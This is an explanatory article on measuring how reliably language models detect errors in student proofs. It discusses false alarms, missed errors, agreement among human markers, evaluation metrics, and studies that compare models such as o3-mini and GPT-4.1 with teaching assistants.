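# How reliably language models find errors in student proofs

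## What feedback on a proof says, and how it can be wrong

A mathematical proof is a sequence of steps leading to the statement its author set out to prove. Each step is a claim and the reason for it. University students write proofs in courses such as discrete mathematics, number theory and linear algebra. They mix ordinary sentences with symbols, so somebody has to read every line to check whether the argument holds.

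That reading is slow, and teaching assistants usually do it. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) reports that students often wait one or two weeks for comments, even in departments that can afford to mark homework. *Grading proofs* (Rebelsky, 2026) describes a teacher's experience of marking proofs during part of a semester of a college algorithms course. Students took approaches Rebelsky had not foreseen, and some made assumptions that looked unreasonable but turned out to be provable, though the students had not proved them. Almost the whole class made the same small mistake of claiming that infinity is the smallest value in the empty set, which has no smallest value. Because students could resubmit, Rebelsky read about twice as many proofs.

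Language models can comment on a student's proof in about a minute. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in response to a prompt. The prompt is everything the model receives, which here includes the instructions, the exercise and the student's proof. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it slower but generally better at logic.

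In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) offered a feedback tool in a discrete mathematics course of 308 students. The tool highlighted passages in a student's proof and attached a comment to each. Students could choose between OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and the quicker GPT-4o. One student liked the tool because it identified the unclear line, while teaching assistants tended to write that something was wrong "in [a] vague sentence". But 12 of the 19 students interviewed found the tool's comments shallower than a teaching assistant's, or less consistent with what the course expected.

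### The parts of a feedback system

Every system starts from the exact wording of the exercise and the student's text. Chen's students pasted in LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians use. The research version of the Imperial College London system that Gohr and colleagues built also accepts photographs. A model transcribes these before any checking begins, so a transcription error will look like the student's mistake.

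The model can optionally be given a reference solution, which is a correct worked proof, and a mark scheme (or rubric), which lists what earns or loses marks. Chen and colleagues put the instructors' answers into the prompt. For a trial on Imperial's homework platform, Gohr and colleagues had the reasoning model o1-mini write the solutions in advance, and nobody edited them. In their research version, a model first adapts a general mark scheme to the exercise. On their grading scale of 0 to 5, a proof that leaves out small logical steps can still earn 4, while one that uses non-trivial properties without proof gets 2. A correct proof that takes a different route from the reference solution is a valid alternative.

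The next task is to divide the proof into steps. Lines make poor steps because some students put a whole argument on one line and others put a single equation. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that cuts the text into the smallest self-contained statements and sorts them into declarations and assertions. A declaration introduces a variable, states the goal or repeats a known fact, while an assertion derives something new. Only assertions go on to the checker, so a sorting mistake can let an error through. In one case, the system mistook a wrong assertion for a repetition of a known fact and did not check it.

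Each step then receives a verdict, which many systems leave to a language model that reads the proof. The Berkeley group instead uses Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Lean accepts only its own strict notation, so a language model has to translate the student's sentences first. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design, tested with GPT-4o-mini, that translates and checks one step at a time and stops at the first failure. If the translation was right, the student's error is in that step. But Lean also rejects a step when the language model has mistranslated it, and LeanTutor could not tell the two cases apart.

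The last part is the explanation, which Patel and colleagues divide into a statement of the error, a hint or question, and an explicit next step. In the Imperial system, a language model writes the comment in one piece, under instructions to be concise, not to be harsh about superficial errors, and to withhold the grade and a corrected proof. Beginners depend heavily on the explanation. *Using Automated Theorem Provers for Mistake Diagnosis in the Didactics of Mathematics* (2020) argues that telling novices a step is false helps them little. A good tutor works out which misconception produced the step and addresses that.

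### A proof with one bad step

Consider the claim that the product of any four consecutive integers is divisible by 24, and a student's proof of it:

1. One of the four integers is divisible by 4.
2. One of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6.
3. So the product is divisible by 4 and by 6.
4. So the product is divisible by 24.

The claim is true. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 is 24, and 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 is 120, which is five times 24. Steps 1 to 3 are valid, but step 4 is not, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. This is the first and only error in the proof.

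A number divisible by two integers is guaranteed to be divisible by their product only when the two share no factor greater than 1. Step 2 is valid because 2 and 3 share no such factor. But 4 and 6 share the factor 2, so step 3 guarantees divisibility only by 12, their lowest common multiple. The even number in step 2 may be the same integer as the multiple of 4 in step 1, in which case the student has counted one factor of 2 twice.

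A short argument repairs the proof. Two of the four integers are even, and one of those is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides the product. One of the four is a multiple of 3, so 3 also divides the product. Since 8 and 3 share no factor greater than 1, 24 divides the product.

The mistake is natural. SATHEE's *Chapter 03 Playing with Numbers*, a chapter of Indian school arithmetic, teaches that a number divisible by 2 and by 3 is divisible by 6. A later exercise asks whether a number divisible by 4 and by 6 must be divisible by 24. Steps 2 and 4 have the same form, so a reader has to look at the particular numbers to see that only one is sound.

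### Five comments on the same proof

The sample comments below are invented, but each is the kind of thing a student might receive.

| Outcome | Sample comment |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | "Steps 1 to 3 are fine. Step 4 does not follow: 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6, but not by 24. Your even number in step 2 might be the multiple of 4 from step 1. How many of the four integers are even?" |
| False alarm on step 2 | "Step 4 does not follow, as 12 shows. Step 2 is also wrong: the even number and the multiple of 3 could be the same integer, so you cannot conclude that 6 divides the product." |
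| Missed error | "Correct. You found that 4 and 6 both divide the product and combined them to reach 24. Clear and well organised." |
| Wrong location | "The proof breaks down at step 3. You showed that one of the integers is divisible by 4, not that the product is." |
| Right line, wrong reason | "Step 4 does not follow. Divisibility by 4 and by 6 gives divisibility by 24 only for positive numbers, and you have not ruled out negative ones." |

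A false alarm is feedback that marks a valid step or proof as wrong or insufficient. The objection to step 2 sounds careful but is mistaken, because the product is both even and a multiple of 3, which makes it a multiple of 6. A student who trusts the comment will rewrite a valid step and may introduce an error. A false alarm can also occur in a proof with no errors, in which case the verdict on the whole proof is wrong too.

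Feedback misses an error when it accepts a wrong step or a gap, or doesn't mention it. Testing the claim on examples will never expose the error in line 4, because every product of four consecutive integers is divisible by 24. A counterexample to the step has to be a number like 12, which is not such a product. To find the error, the reader has to check whether line 4 follows from line 3.

The wrong-location comment is right that the proof fails, but it blames step 3, which is valid because anything that divides one of the integers divides their product. The comment counts as a false alarm on step 3 and a missed error on step 4 if it is graded step by step, but as a correct verdict if it is graded on the whole proof.

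The last comment would pass a test that checks only for the correct line. But its reason makes no sense, because 12 is positive, and a student who acts on it may add "assume the integers are positive" without fixing the faulty inference. Guo and colleagues found this kind of weakness in their own system. Experts judged that 61 of 97 messages about failed steps (63%) reflected what was wrong. The system used Lean to check the steps, and a language model then reworded Lean's error messages without seeing the student's proof. Those error messages often concerned much finer details than the student had written out, so the system could correctly reject a step but give an explanation that the student could not connect to the flaw.

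### Kinds of fault, and what a course allows

A comment can name the right line and still misjudge what sort of fault it contains. At least four kinds need separating.

A false statement is wrong in itself. An example would be the claim that one of any four consecutive integers is divisible by 5, which fails for 1, 2, 3 and 4. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for proof writing and checking, has separate categories for false intermediate claims, calculation slips and incomplete arguments. An invalid inference, such as the one in step 4, draws a conclusion by a rule that fails in other cases.

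A gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but does not follow from what the student has shown or may assume. Suppose the student had written only that two of the integers are even, so 8 divides the product. The conclusion is true, but two even numbers guarantee only a factor of 4. The student also needed to state that one of the two even integers is a multiple of 4.

Poor presentation, such as bad layout, clumsy notation or misspelt words, makes a proof harder to follow but leaves its logic intact. The professors studied in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (Moore, 2016) considered logical correctness and clarity among the most important qualities of a proof, and gave notation, layout, grammar and punctuation little weight in the score.

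The definitions of an invalid inference and a gap overlap. Step 4 is an invalid inference, but it also meets the definition of a gap because its conclusion is true and unproved. It differs from a mere omission because the student gives a reason and the reason is bad. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a checking prompt that makes roughly this distinction. It counts a logical fallacy as a critical error, and a step with a possibly correct conclusion but an incomplete argument as a justification gap. Step 4 is a fallacy, but a checker that looks mainly at the conclusion could classify it as a gap.

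Other prompts judge how serious an error is by how easily a reader could fix the proof. Under the rule in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a gap is critical only if the rest of the argument depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a separate category for a wrong justification that a little local work can fix. Step 4 might well count as minor under either rule, because any competent reader can supply the repair in a few lines. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a theorem holds, but not for an exercise on divisibility, where the feedback should catch the student's misunderstanding of step 4.

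How much a student must write down depends on course conventions, which set what students may assume, skip or cite without proof. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, showed nine mathematicians short number-theory and trigonometry proofs that left out small details, such as the remark that a certain number is even. The mathematicians first heard that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and then that a student had written them. Most accepted the colleague's version but were more critical of the same words from a student. One wanted even the easiest steps written out in an introductory proof course but would accept serious gaps in a later course if the idea was right. Three said they would be stricter on homework than in an exam. The study shows that experts do not judge a proof by its text alone, but its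 sample, all from one university, is too small to show how common each view is.

The same holds for step 2. If a class has learnt the rule for divisibility by 6, students can use it without justifying it, and the comment "Justify this" is a false alarm. In a course that builds arithmetic up from axioms, that comment is useful, because a marker might fairly ask why divisibility by 2 and by 3 gives divisibility by 6.

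A model can raise false objections when its prompt leaves out the course's conventions. When Gohr and colleagues ran their system with OpenAI's o4-mini on model solutions from a first-year course, most of its objections came from missing context. The prompt did not state, for instance, whether students could use prime factorisation or how the course numbered its axioms. The researchers concluded that listing the permitted assumptions in the prompt would avoid most of these false alarms. For the trial with students, they added such context to each question. The drawback was that the model received a different question from the one on the student's screen.

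Conventions can also rule out a correct argument. Gohr and colleagues tested models on a proof that used Dirichlet's theorem, a deep result about prime numbers, in what the prompt described as an early course on elementary number theory. Both o4-mini and GPT-5 accepted the main idea but objected that the theorem was too advanced for the course, which was the response the researchers wanted. GPT-4.1 instead raised a false alarm by rejecting a correct piece of arithmetic.

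Formal checking does not remove the problem, since a proof can pass Lean's check and still skip a step that the instructor wants to see. Guo and colleagues therefore keep a list of facts that match the mark scheme, and their system warns of a large jump when Lean needs more than one of them to justify a single step. Automatic markers had trouble with unstated norms well before language models. *Proof Blocks* (2021), which concerns exercises where students assemble a proof from ready-made lines, describes correct answers that the marker rejected because the question's author had built in a stylistic convention. For example, mathematicians usually finish the base case of an induction before starting the inductive step, but the logic does not require that order. The paper recommends telling students in the question when the order matters.

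## How the accuracy of feedback is measured

Researchers need a correct verdict on a proof to identify false alarms and missed errors in a model's feedback. That verdict usually comes from a mathematician or teaching assistant who has read the proof. Markers often disagree, and when two contradict each other, a model cannot agree with both.

### How far human markers agree

Moore asked four mathematics professors to score six proofs out of 10. Undergraduates had written the proofs in discrete mathematics or geometry courses. In a second interview, the professors read one another's marks and comments, re-marked three of the proofs and scored a seventh. For five of the seven proofs, the scores varied by at least 3 points.

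Four professors are too few to show how large such disagreements usually are. At Imperial College London, Gohr and colleagues assembled a bigger set of 65 answers to first-year exercises on number systems and vector geometry. Three student co-authors wrote the answers and deliberately put misconceptions into some. One person marked the whole set from 0 to 5 and two others marked half each, so every answer received two independent marks.

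The two marks were identical for 32.3% of the answers and within one point of each other for 72.3%. The markers differed by two points or more on the other 18 answers. The correlation between the marks was 0.49, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. The 72.3% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the scale has only six marks and two people who picked marks at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

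One author then reviewed every disagreement and decided the final grade. The Imperial team judged its models against these reconciled grades.

A detailed mark scheme probably helps experts agree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale of 0 to 7. Their marks correlated at 0.89, although they gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions. But the researchers made these solutions by inserting errors into correct proofs. They chose each error to match a particular deduction in the mark scheme, which students' errors will not fit as neatly.

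### Overlooking an error and weighing it differently

Two markers can give the same proof different marks because one overlooked an error, or because both noticed it but weighed it differently. *When Mathematicians Grade Proofs, Why Don't They Agree?* (Moore, 2014) attributes the spread in the professors' scores to four factors: performance errors, the marker's disposition toward grading, judgements about the seriousness of an error and the student's understanding, and context. Gohr and colleagues, who compared their own results with Moore's, note that judgements of seriousness accounted for more of the variation than plain marking mistakes.

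People can disagree about a proof even when nobody has overlooked anything. For example, in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave eight mathematicians a five-line proof that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, and told them that it came from a student in an introductory proof course. The student supposes that n² = 3x for some integer x, rewrites this as n × n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n.

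All eight saw that the gap could be filled with the theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors, since 3 is prime. But they did not know whether the class had already proved this theorem. Five rejected the proof, two accepted it and one declined to judge. One of the five who rejected it reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class already had the theorem, so the student could not have been entitled to use it.

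Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found similar, substantial disagreement on a larger scale when they asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually kept their verdict even after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. This suggests that they had not simply overlooked the flaw, though some may just have been reluctant to back down.

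Other studies found more agreement. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs but split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they considered atypical. Davies and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which mathematicians compared students' texts with one another and made highly consistent judgements. Inglis and Alcock, however, tracked readers' eye movements in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* and concluded that mathematicians sometimes disagree even about short proofs. They point out that an earlier claim of "remarkably uniform agreement" among mathematicians was not based on any study of mathematicians.

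These findings are easier to reconcile if most of the disagreement is about gaps. All of Weber's participants rejected a student's proof that assumed its own conclusion, but they disagreed about whether to accept a true step given without a reason, which depends on what the course allows.

When markers weigh a gap differently, stating the course's conventions can bring them closer together, and the model can be given the same statement. An overlooked error is a more serious problem because it makes the reference verdict wrong, so a model that finds the error appears to have raised a false alarm. This can happen even with official solutions. Gohr and colleagues had o4-mini check official first-year solutions, and it found two that proved the wrong statement and one with a calculation mistake. Anyone who assumed that every official solution was valid would have counted those three findings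 against the model.

Experts do not check every step in full. Weber's participants judged 225 assertions across eight arguments and accepted 122 of them immediately and without comment. In 19 other cases they accepted a general claim after trying some examples, and twice a single example was enough. They paused to think mostly when reading advanced arguments they believed a mathematician had written, so they may be more suspicious of students' work.

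### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Once markers have labelled each step as valid or wrong, where "wrong" includes gaps, researchers can count how often a system's flags match the labels. The table gives the usual measures.

| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Wrong steps flagged ÷ all steps flagged | Errors that the system never flags |
| Recall | Wrong steps flagged ÷ all wrong steps | False alarms, since flagging every step gives 100% |
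| False alarm rate | Valid steps flagged ÷ all valid steps | What share of the flags a student sees are false |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | Whether the system mostly raises false alarms or mostly misses errors |
| Binary accuracy | Proofs with the right verdict, valid or invalid ÷ all proofs | Whether the feedback blames the right step |
| Exact accuracy | (Valid proofs accepted + invalid proofs whose first error the system names) ÷ all proofs | Errors after the first, and whether the explanation is right |

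F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. Because it weights them equally, two systems that a student would have good reason to treat differently can get the same score. A system with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.72, and so does a system with 60% precision and 90% recall. Nine in ten of the first system's comments are right, but it misses four in ten errors. The second system misses only one error in ten, but four in ten of its comments are false alarms.

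In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on single steps of proofs in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". The exercises came from a university course, but language models simulating students wrote the steps. To avoid disagreement between human markers, the researchers had a program work out every step the rules allow. This is feasible in a small formal system, but not for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

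Qwen-3-32B and Mistral Large both had an F1 of 0.58 at recognising valid alternatives when their prompts contained only the best next step, but their error rates differed. Qwen called 55% of valid alternatives incorrect and accepted 28% of incorrect steps, while Mistral's rates were 26% and 54%. Yasir and colleagues therefore report the two error rates separately, as over-rejection and over-validation.

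Binary accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of valid and invalid proofs in the test. If 90% of the proofs are valid, a program that accepts everything scores 90%. Under this measure, a program gets full credit for rejecting an invalid proof even if it locates the error in the wrong step, as in the comment that placed it at step 3 of the proof about four consecutive integers.

Exact accuracy gives that comment no credit. The measure usually covers only the first error because later steps are hard to label. A step may follow correctly from an earlier false claim, and markers can reasonably differ about whether to call it wrong. But even the first error is uncertain when it is a gap. In the proof that 3 divides n, five of Weber's mathematicians would presumably have placed an error at the last inference, while two would have recorded no error. Whichever label the test uses, a model that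 gives the other answer loses marks.

### Why strong students see mostly false alarms

Precision depends on both the system and how often students are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a system checks 1,000 steps and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 4% of the valid ones.

| Share of steps that are wrong | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 20 | 96% |
| 10% | 90 | 36 | 71% |
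| 2% | 18 | about 39 | 31% |

The share of a system's flags that are false depends on how many of the steps are wrong. Suppose a system checks 1,000 steps and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 4% of the valid ones. If 10% of the steps are wrong, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong steps and 36 of the 900 valid ones, so about 29% of its flags are false. If only 2% are wrong, the same system flags 18 of the 20 wrong steps and about 39 of the 980 valid ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags are false.

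In general, if p is the share of steps that are wrong, R is the recall and F is the false alarm rate, then

precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F).

With these rates, false flags outnumber correct ones when fewer than about 4.3% of the steps are wrong, so strong students will see mostly false flags. The same can happen to any student who uses the system repeatedly on one proof. As the student corrects the real errors, a larger share of the flags in the next round will be false.

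Overall accuracy can rise even as precision falls. The system labels 95.4% of steps correctly when 10% of them are wrong and 95.9% when 2% are wrong, but its precision is less than half as high in the second case. Because precision depends on how many steps are wrong, a test where half the steps are wrong is a poor guide to precision in a class where most steps are right. It is more useful to report recall and the false alarm rate, from which an instructor can estimate the precision for a particular class. Even those rates may shift if the class makes subtler errors than the ones in the test.

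The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of steps in a proof. If each valid step has a 4% chance of being falsely flagged, and these false flags are independent, a valid ten-step proof has a 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, chance of receiving none. About a third of such proofs therefore receive at least one. To reduce that to one proof in twenty, the false alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

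The assumption of independence is doubtful. A model without information about a course convention may wrongly flag every step that relies on it, so false flags will tend to cluster in the same proofs, and fewer proofs will contain one than independence would predict. At a rate of 4% per step, the share of ten-step proofs with at least one false flag could be anywhere from 4%, if the flags always occur together, to 40%, if they never do. Researchers can measure this share directly by also counting the valid proofs that receive any false flag.

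### Comparing marks

Many studies compare marks because instructors already have them. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. If x and y are the two marks for each proof, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Correlation is unaffected by consistent harshness or leniency. If one marker gives four proofs 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the markers never agree. To a lesser degree, real experts' marks can also correlate strongly without matching. In a separate check by Ospanov and colleagues on 50 machine-made flawed proofs, two experts' marks correlated more strongly than on the solutions made by hand (0.94 compared with 0.89) but matched exactly less often (51% compared with 58%).

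Quadratic weighted kappa takes some account of these differences. It compares the disagreement that actually occurs with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ = 1 − Σ w(i,j) O(i,j) ÷ Σ w(i,j) E(i,j), with w(i,j) = (i − j)² ÷ (N − 1)².

N is the number of possible marks. O(i,j) is the share of proofs to which one marker gives i and the other gives j. E(i,j) is the share expected if each marker gave each mark as often as before, but independently of the other marker. The weight w grows with the square of the difference between the marks, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

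Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an acceptable weighted kappa for automated scoring in general education, but caution that requirements differ between fields. Their two experts reached 0.76 on the hand-made solutions. Under ordinary prompting, none of the 14 models they tested on these solutions reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a mark scheme. Reaching 0.70 would not guarantee that a model often gives the same mark as an expert, since the two imaginary markers who never agree have a kappa of 0.71.

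Kappa can also be low despite good agreement when nearly all the marks are the same. If two markers in a strong class of 100 students each give 95 proofs a 5 and five proofs a 4, but choose different proofs for the 4s, they agree exactly on 90% of the proofs and never differ by more than a point. Yet their kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. This fairly describes their ability to pick out the weaker proofs, but it exaggerates how much students' marks depend on who reads them.

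Researchers therefore often report the average difference between the marks, or bias, alongside kappa. When Ospanov and colleagues gave several models the same standard prompt with a reference solution and a mark scheme, DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 0.69 points too low on average and Kimi-K2.5 marked 2.24 points too high. Marking too high on average suggests that a model misses errors or treats them too lightly, while marking too low suggests that it reports errors that aren't there or treats errors too harshly. The bias can still be close to zero if a model marks too high and too low about equally often.

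### Grading from the feedback alone

Gohr and colleagues measured the accuracy of written feedback indirectly. They asked a second language model to infer a mark from each comment, then compared that mark with the reconciled human one. The idea is that a reader should be able to work out roughly what mark a proof deserves from an accurate description of its faults. The researchers acknowledge that expert ratings of the comments would probably be more reliable. But experts would have to rate new comments after every change to the system, while the human marks can be reused.

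The grader, the model that infers the mark, receives the exercise, the comment and a description of the six grade levels. It never receives the student's proof, since it could then mark the proof itself and ignore the comment. However, a feedback system that copied out the student's proof would still let the grader mark it directly, and could score well without offering any feedback. The researchers recognised this risk and accepted it. Ordinary comments may cause a weaker form of the same problem, because they often restate much of the student's argument.

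To make the test harder, Gohr and colleagues used five graders, most of them small models, and counted only the lowest of the five correlations. Small models are less able to do the mathematics themselves, so they have to rely on the comment. The researchers also argue that if a weak model misunderstands a comment, a struggling student might too. They admit that weak models are a very rough stand-in for students, and a model may well misunderstand different comments than a student would.

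The researchers tested 40 combinations of a model and a set of instructions. The best was GPT-4.1 with instructions to write a mark scheme for the exercise first and then the feedback. Its lowest correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.49 between the human markers. This does not show that GPT-4.1 marks better than people, because the two correlations measure different things. The 0.49 is between two individual markers, each with their own slips and habits, whereas the 0.57 is between the model and reconciled grades, from which the review should have removed some of those slips. The sample is also small, at 65 answers, so a conventional 95% confidence interval around 0.57 runs from about 0.38 to 0.72. The researchers had also already used 32 of the questions while developing their prompts.

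Measured accuracy can depend more on the model that infers marks from the feedback than on the feedback itself. For the same set of comments by GPT-5, the correlation was 0.55 when GPT-5-mini inferred the marks and 0.04 when GPT-4.1-nano did, so the low figure mainly reflects how GPT-4.1-nano read the comments.

Small changes in wording also had a large effect on the marks. Before testing any models, the researchers checked the method on feedback written by people, with GPT-4o as the grader. Comments containing "correctly identifies" received low marks even when the proof was right. Replacing the phrase with "proves" or "constructs" could raise the mark from 0 to 5. Perhaps "correctly identifies" suggests only a promising start, which earns just one point under the mark scheme. The phrase is common in models' feedback. When Gohr and colleagues tried GPT-5 on a harder exercise, its comment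 on a valid proof listed the strengths first and began with the same phrase. Some of GPT-5's low correlations may therefore be due to its phrasing rather than its judgement of the proofs.

After this discovery, the researchers reworded some of the human feedback. They also tried several grading prompts (fewer than 20) and kept the one whose marks best matched the human marks. The check on human feedback therefore shows that the method can work after some tuning, but not that it works for comments in an unfamiliar style.

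A small comparison by hand gives another reason to be cautious about choosing a model by its correlation. The team wrote five unusual or difficult test cases, gave the models the instructions that had done best in the main test, and read the feedback themselves. GPT-4.1, which had the highest correlation in the main test, failed on all five, while GPT-5 and o4-mini each did well on two. Five cases cannot overturn the main result, and these were harder than first-year homework.

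### Rating the comments themselves

The more direct approach is to have people score the comments. Yasir and colleagues used four scales, each from 1 to 3, adapted from a 2025 taxonomy by Maurya and colleagues for judging how well AI tutors teach.

| Scale | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Contains errors that would mislead the student | Everything in the comment is accurate |
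| Error identification | Misses the error or names the wrong one | Names the specific error, or confirms that the step is right |
| Revealing the answer | Guides the student without giving the answer away | States the rule or the next step outright |
| Actionability | Leaves the student unable to proceed | Gives clear, specific guidance |

A comment that says only that something is wrong would get a 2 for error identification. A high score is good on three of the four scales, but a high score for revealing the answer usually means that the comment contains work the student should have done. Averaging the four scores would therefore make little sense.

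Two of the paper's co-authors, a graduate researcher and an instructor who knew the logic course's tutoring software, rated 100 comments for each of three prompts without knowing which model or prompt had produced each comment. They first practised on 20 shared examples and discussed their disagreements, then rated more examples separately until their kappa exceeded 0.80 on every scale. They used three-point scales because finer distinctions would have been hard to apply consistently. Their agreement shows that two trained people can use the scales in the same way, but instructors without that training might agree much less.

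Average scores were lowest for error identification and actionability. In one example, the student started from "not (not G and B)" and concluded "G and B" by cancelling the two negations. This is wrong, because if G is true and B is false, the starting statement is true and the conclusion is false. One comment called the step "a good attempt" and suggested De Morgan's law, which is the right rule to use here. According to Yasir and colleagues, the comment directed the student to the expected step without identifying the error. A student could follow the advice and still believe the cancellation was valid.

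Ratings like these capture errors in feedback that marks cannot. In the proof that the product of four consecutive integers is divisible by 24, one comment correctly faults step 4 and another wrongly faults step 3. Both describe a sound approach with one significant gap, which earns 3 out of 5 on the Imperial scale, so a grader would probably infer the same mark from each. A system could blame the wrong step in every faulty proof, giving it an exact accuracy of zero on those proofs, and still agree perfectly with human marks if it judged the seriousness of the faults correctly.

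The scale for error identification would expose such a system, but it does not separate a wrong location from a wrong explanation. A comment that correctly places the error in step 4 but wrongly attributes it to negative numbers could get the same score of 1 as a comment that places the error in step 3. To tell them apart, raters have to record separately which step the comment marks as wrong and whether its explanation is right.

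## False alarms on valid steps

Studies of real courses mostly compare a model's marks with those of teaching staff. A model may give a low mark because it marks a valid step as wrong or because it deducts too many points for a real mistake, so these studies show strictness more clearly than false alarms.

### Stricter marks than teaching assistants give

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) sampled 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question on an assignment in an undergraduate course on economics and computing at Princeton. The question had five parts that built on one another. One of three graduate teaching assistants and one of three undergraduate teaching assistants marked each answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model that the course had chosen in spring 2025, marked all 30. For each part, the markers picked one of several descriptions of solution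 quality, from "fundamentally flawed" to "fully correct", and did the same for writing quality.

Two copies of o3-mini marked each answer separately, and a third copy chose the better result. The prompt contained the mark scheme and the instructor's solution, with a reminder that students did not have to follow that solution. The table shows how often two markers picked the same description of solution quality.

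| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and o3-mini | Undergraduate and o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All parts | 86.7% | 67.3% | 62.7% |

Parts B and E are the most informative because the graduate and undergraduate assistants almost always agreed on them. They often disagreed on parts C and D, so a model could not have matched both. The two groups gave the same answer in all 30 cases on part B and in 28 of 30 on part E, while o3-mini matched the graduates in only 22 cases on part B and 10 on part E. Even with so few answers, the gap on part E is too wide to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for agreement on that part is 83% to 100% between graduates and undergraduates, and 20% to 47% between graduates and o3-mini. For all parts together,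 the intervals overlap.

Mahinpei and colleagues read through the disagreements. When the two assistants who marked an answer differed, one had often overlooked an error. When o3-mini differed from an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but given the answer a lower rating than the assistant did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course lets them skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's. Only the last two patterns are false alarms. The researchers do not report how often each pattern occurred, so the 33.3% cannot be converted into a false alarm rate.

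They suggest that agreement fell in the later parts because markers there have to decide how far to forgive an earlier mistake. That is plausible, but data from a single question can't separate the effect of a part's position from the effect of its content.

A smaller test that the team ran while choosing its prompt comes closer to measuring false alarms, because it reports answers without mistakes separately. On two long proof questions, o3-mini had the instructor's solution and chose the same description of solution quality as the human marker for 52% of these answers, though the interval is wide, from 30% to 73%. If the human markers gave these answers the top description, as seems likely, the model marked down about half of them. On two short-answer questions, agreement was 85%.

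Agreement on the long questions fell to 5% when the prompt included an already graded example instead of the instructor's solution. The example was meant to help the model, but it made the model reject almost all the faultless work, possibly because the model was copying the example's mark.

### Valid steps off the expected path

Yasir and colleagues were able to measure false alarms on single steps directly because their program listed every permitted step in propositional logic. They took 516 unfinished proofs from the logs of a tutoring program that a discrete mathematics course used in spring 2023. Each of seven models wrote one next step for every proof, then judged its own step three times, with different information in the prompt each time. This produced 10,836 pairs of a step and its feedback (516 × 7 × 3).

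The models had to classify each step as optimal, a valid alternative, or incorrect. Suppose a student knows "A and B" and "if A then C", and wants to prove C. Inferring A is optimal because C then follows at once. Inferring B is a valid alternative because it follows from "A and B" but brings the proof no closer to C. Inferring "not B" is incorrect. A step also counts as incorrect if it reaches a true statement but cites the wrong rule or the wrong earlier statements.

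This notion of a valid alternative is narrower than a different route to the goal, because many of these steps are detours. A tutor could reasonably tell the student that B does not help, but saying that B does not follow would be a false alarm.

Over-rejection is the share of valid alternatives that a model calls incorrect, which corresponds to the false alarm rate restricted to valid alternatives. Over-validation is the share of incorrect steps that a model calls valid, which corresponds to the rate of missed errors.

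| Model | Over-rejection | Over-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 55% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

The models that rejected the fewest valid alternatives accepted the most incorrect steps. Gemini marked nearly every step valid, so an instructor who chose it for its low rate of false alarms would get a tool that accepts seven in ten incorrect steps. Llama marked nearly every step incorrect unless it matched the expert's.

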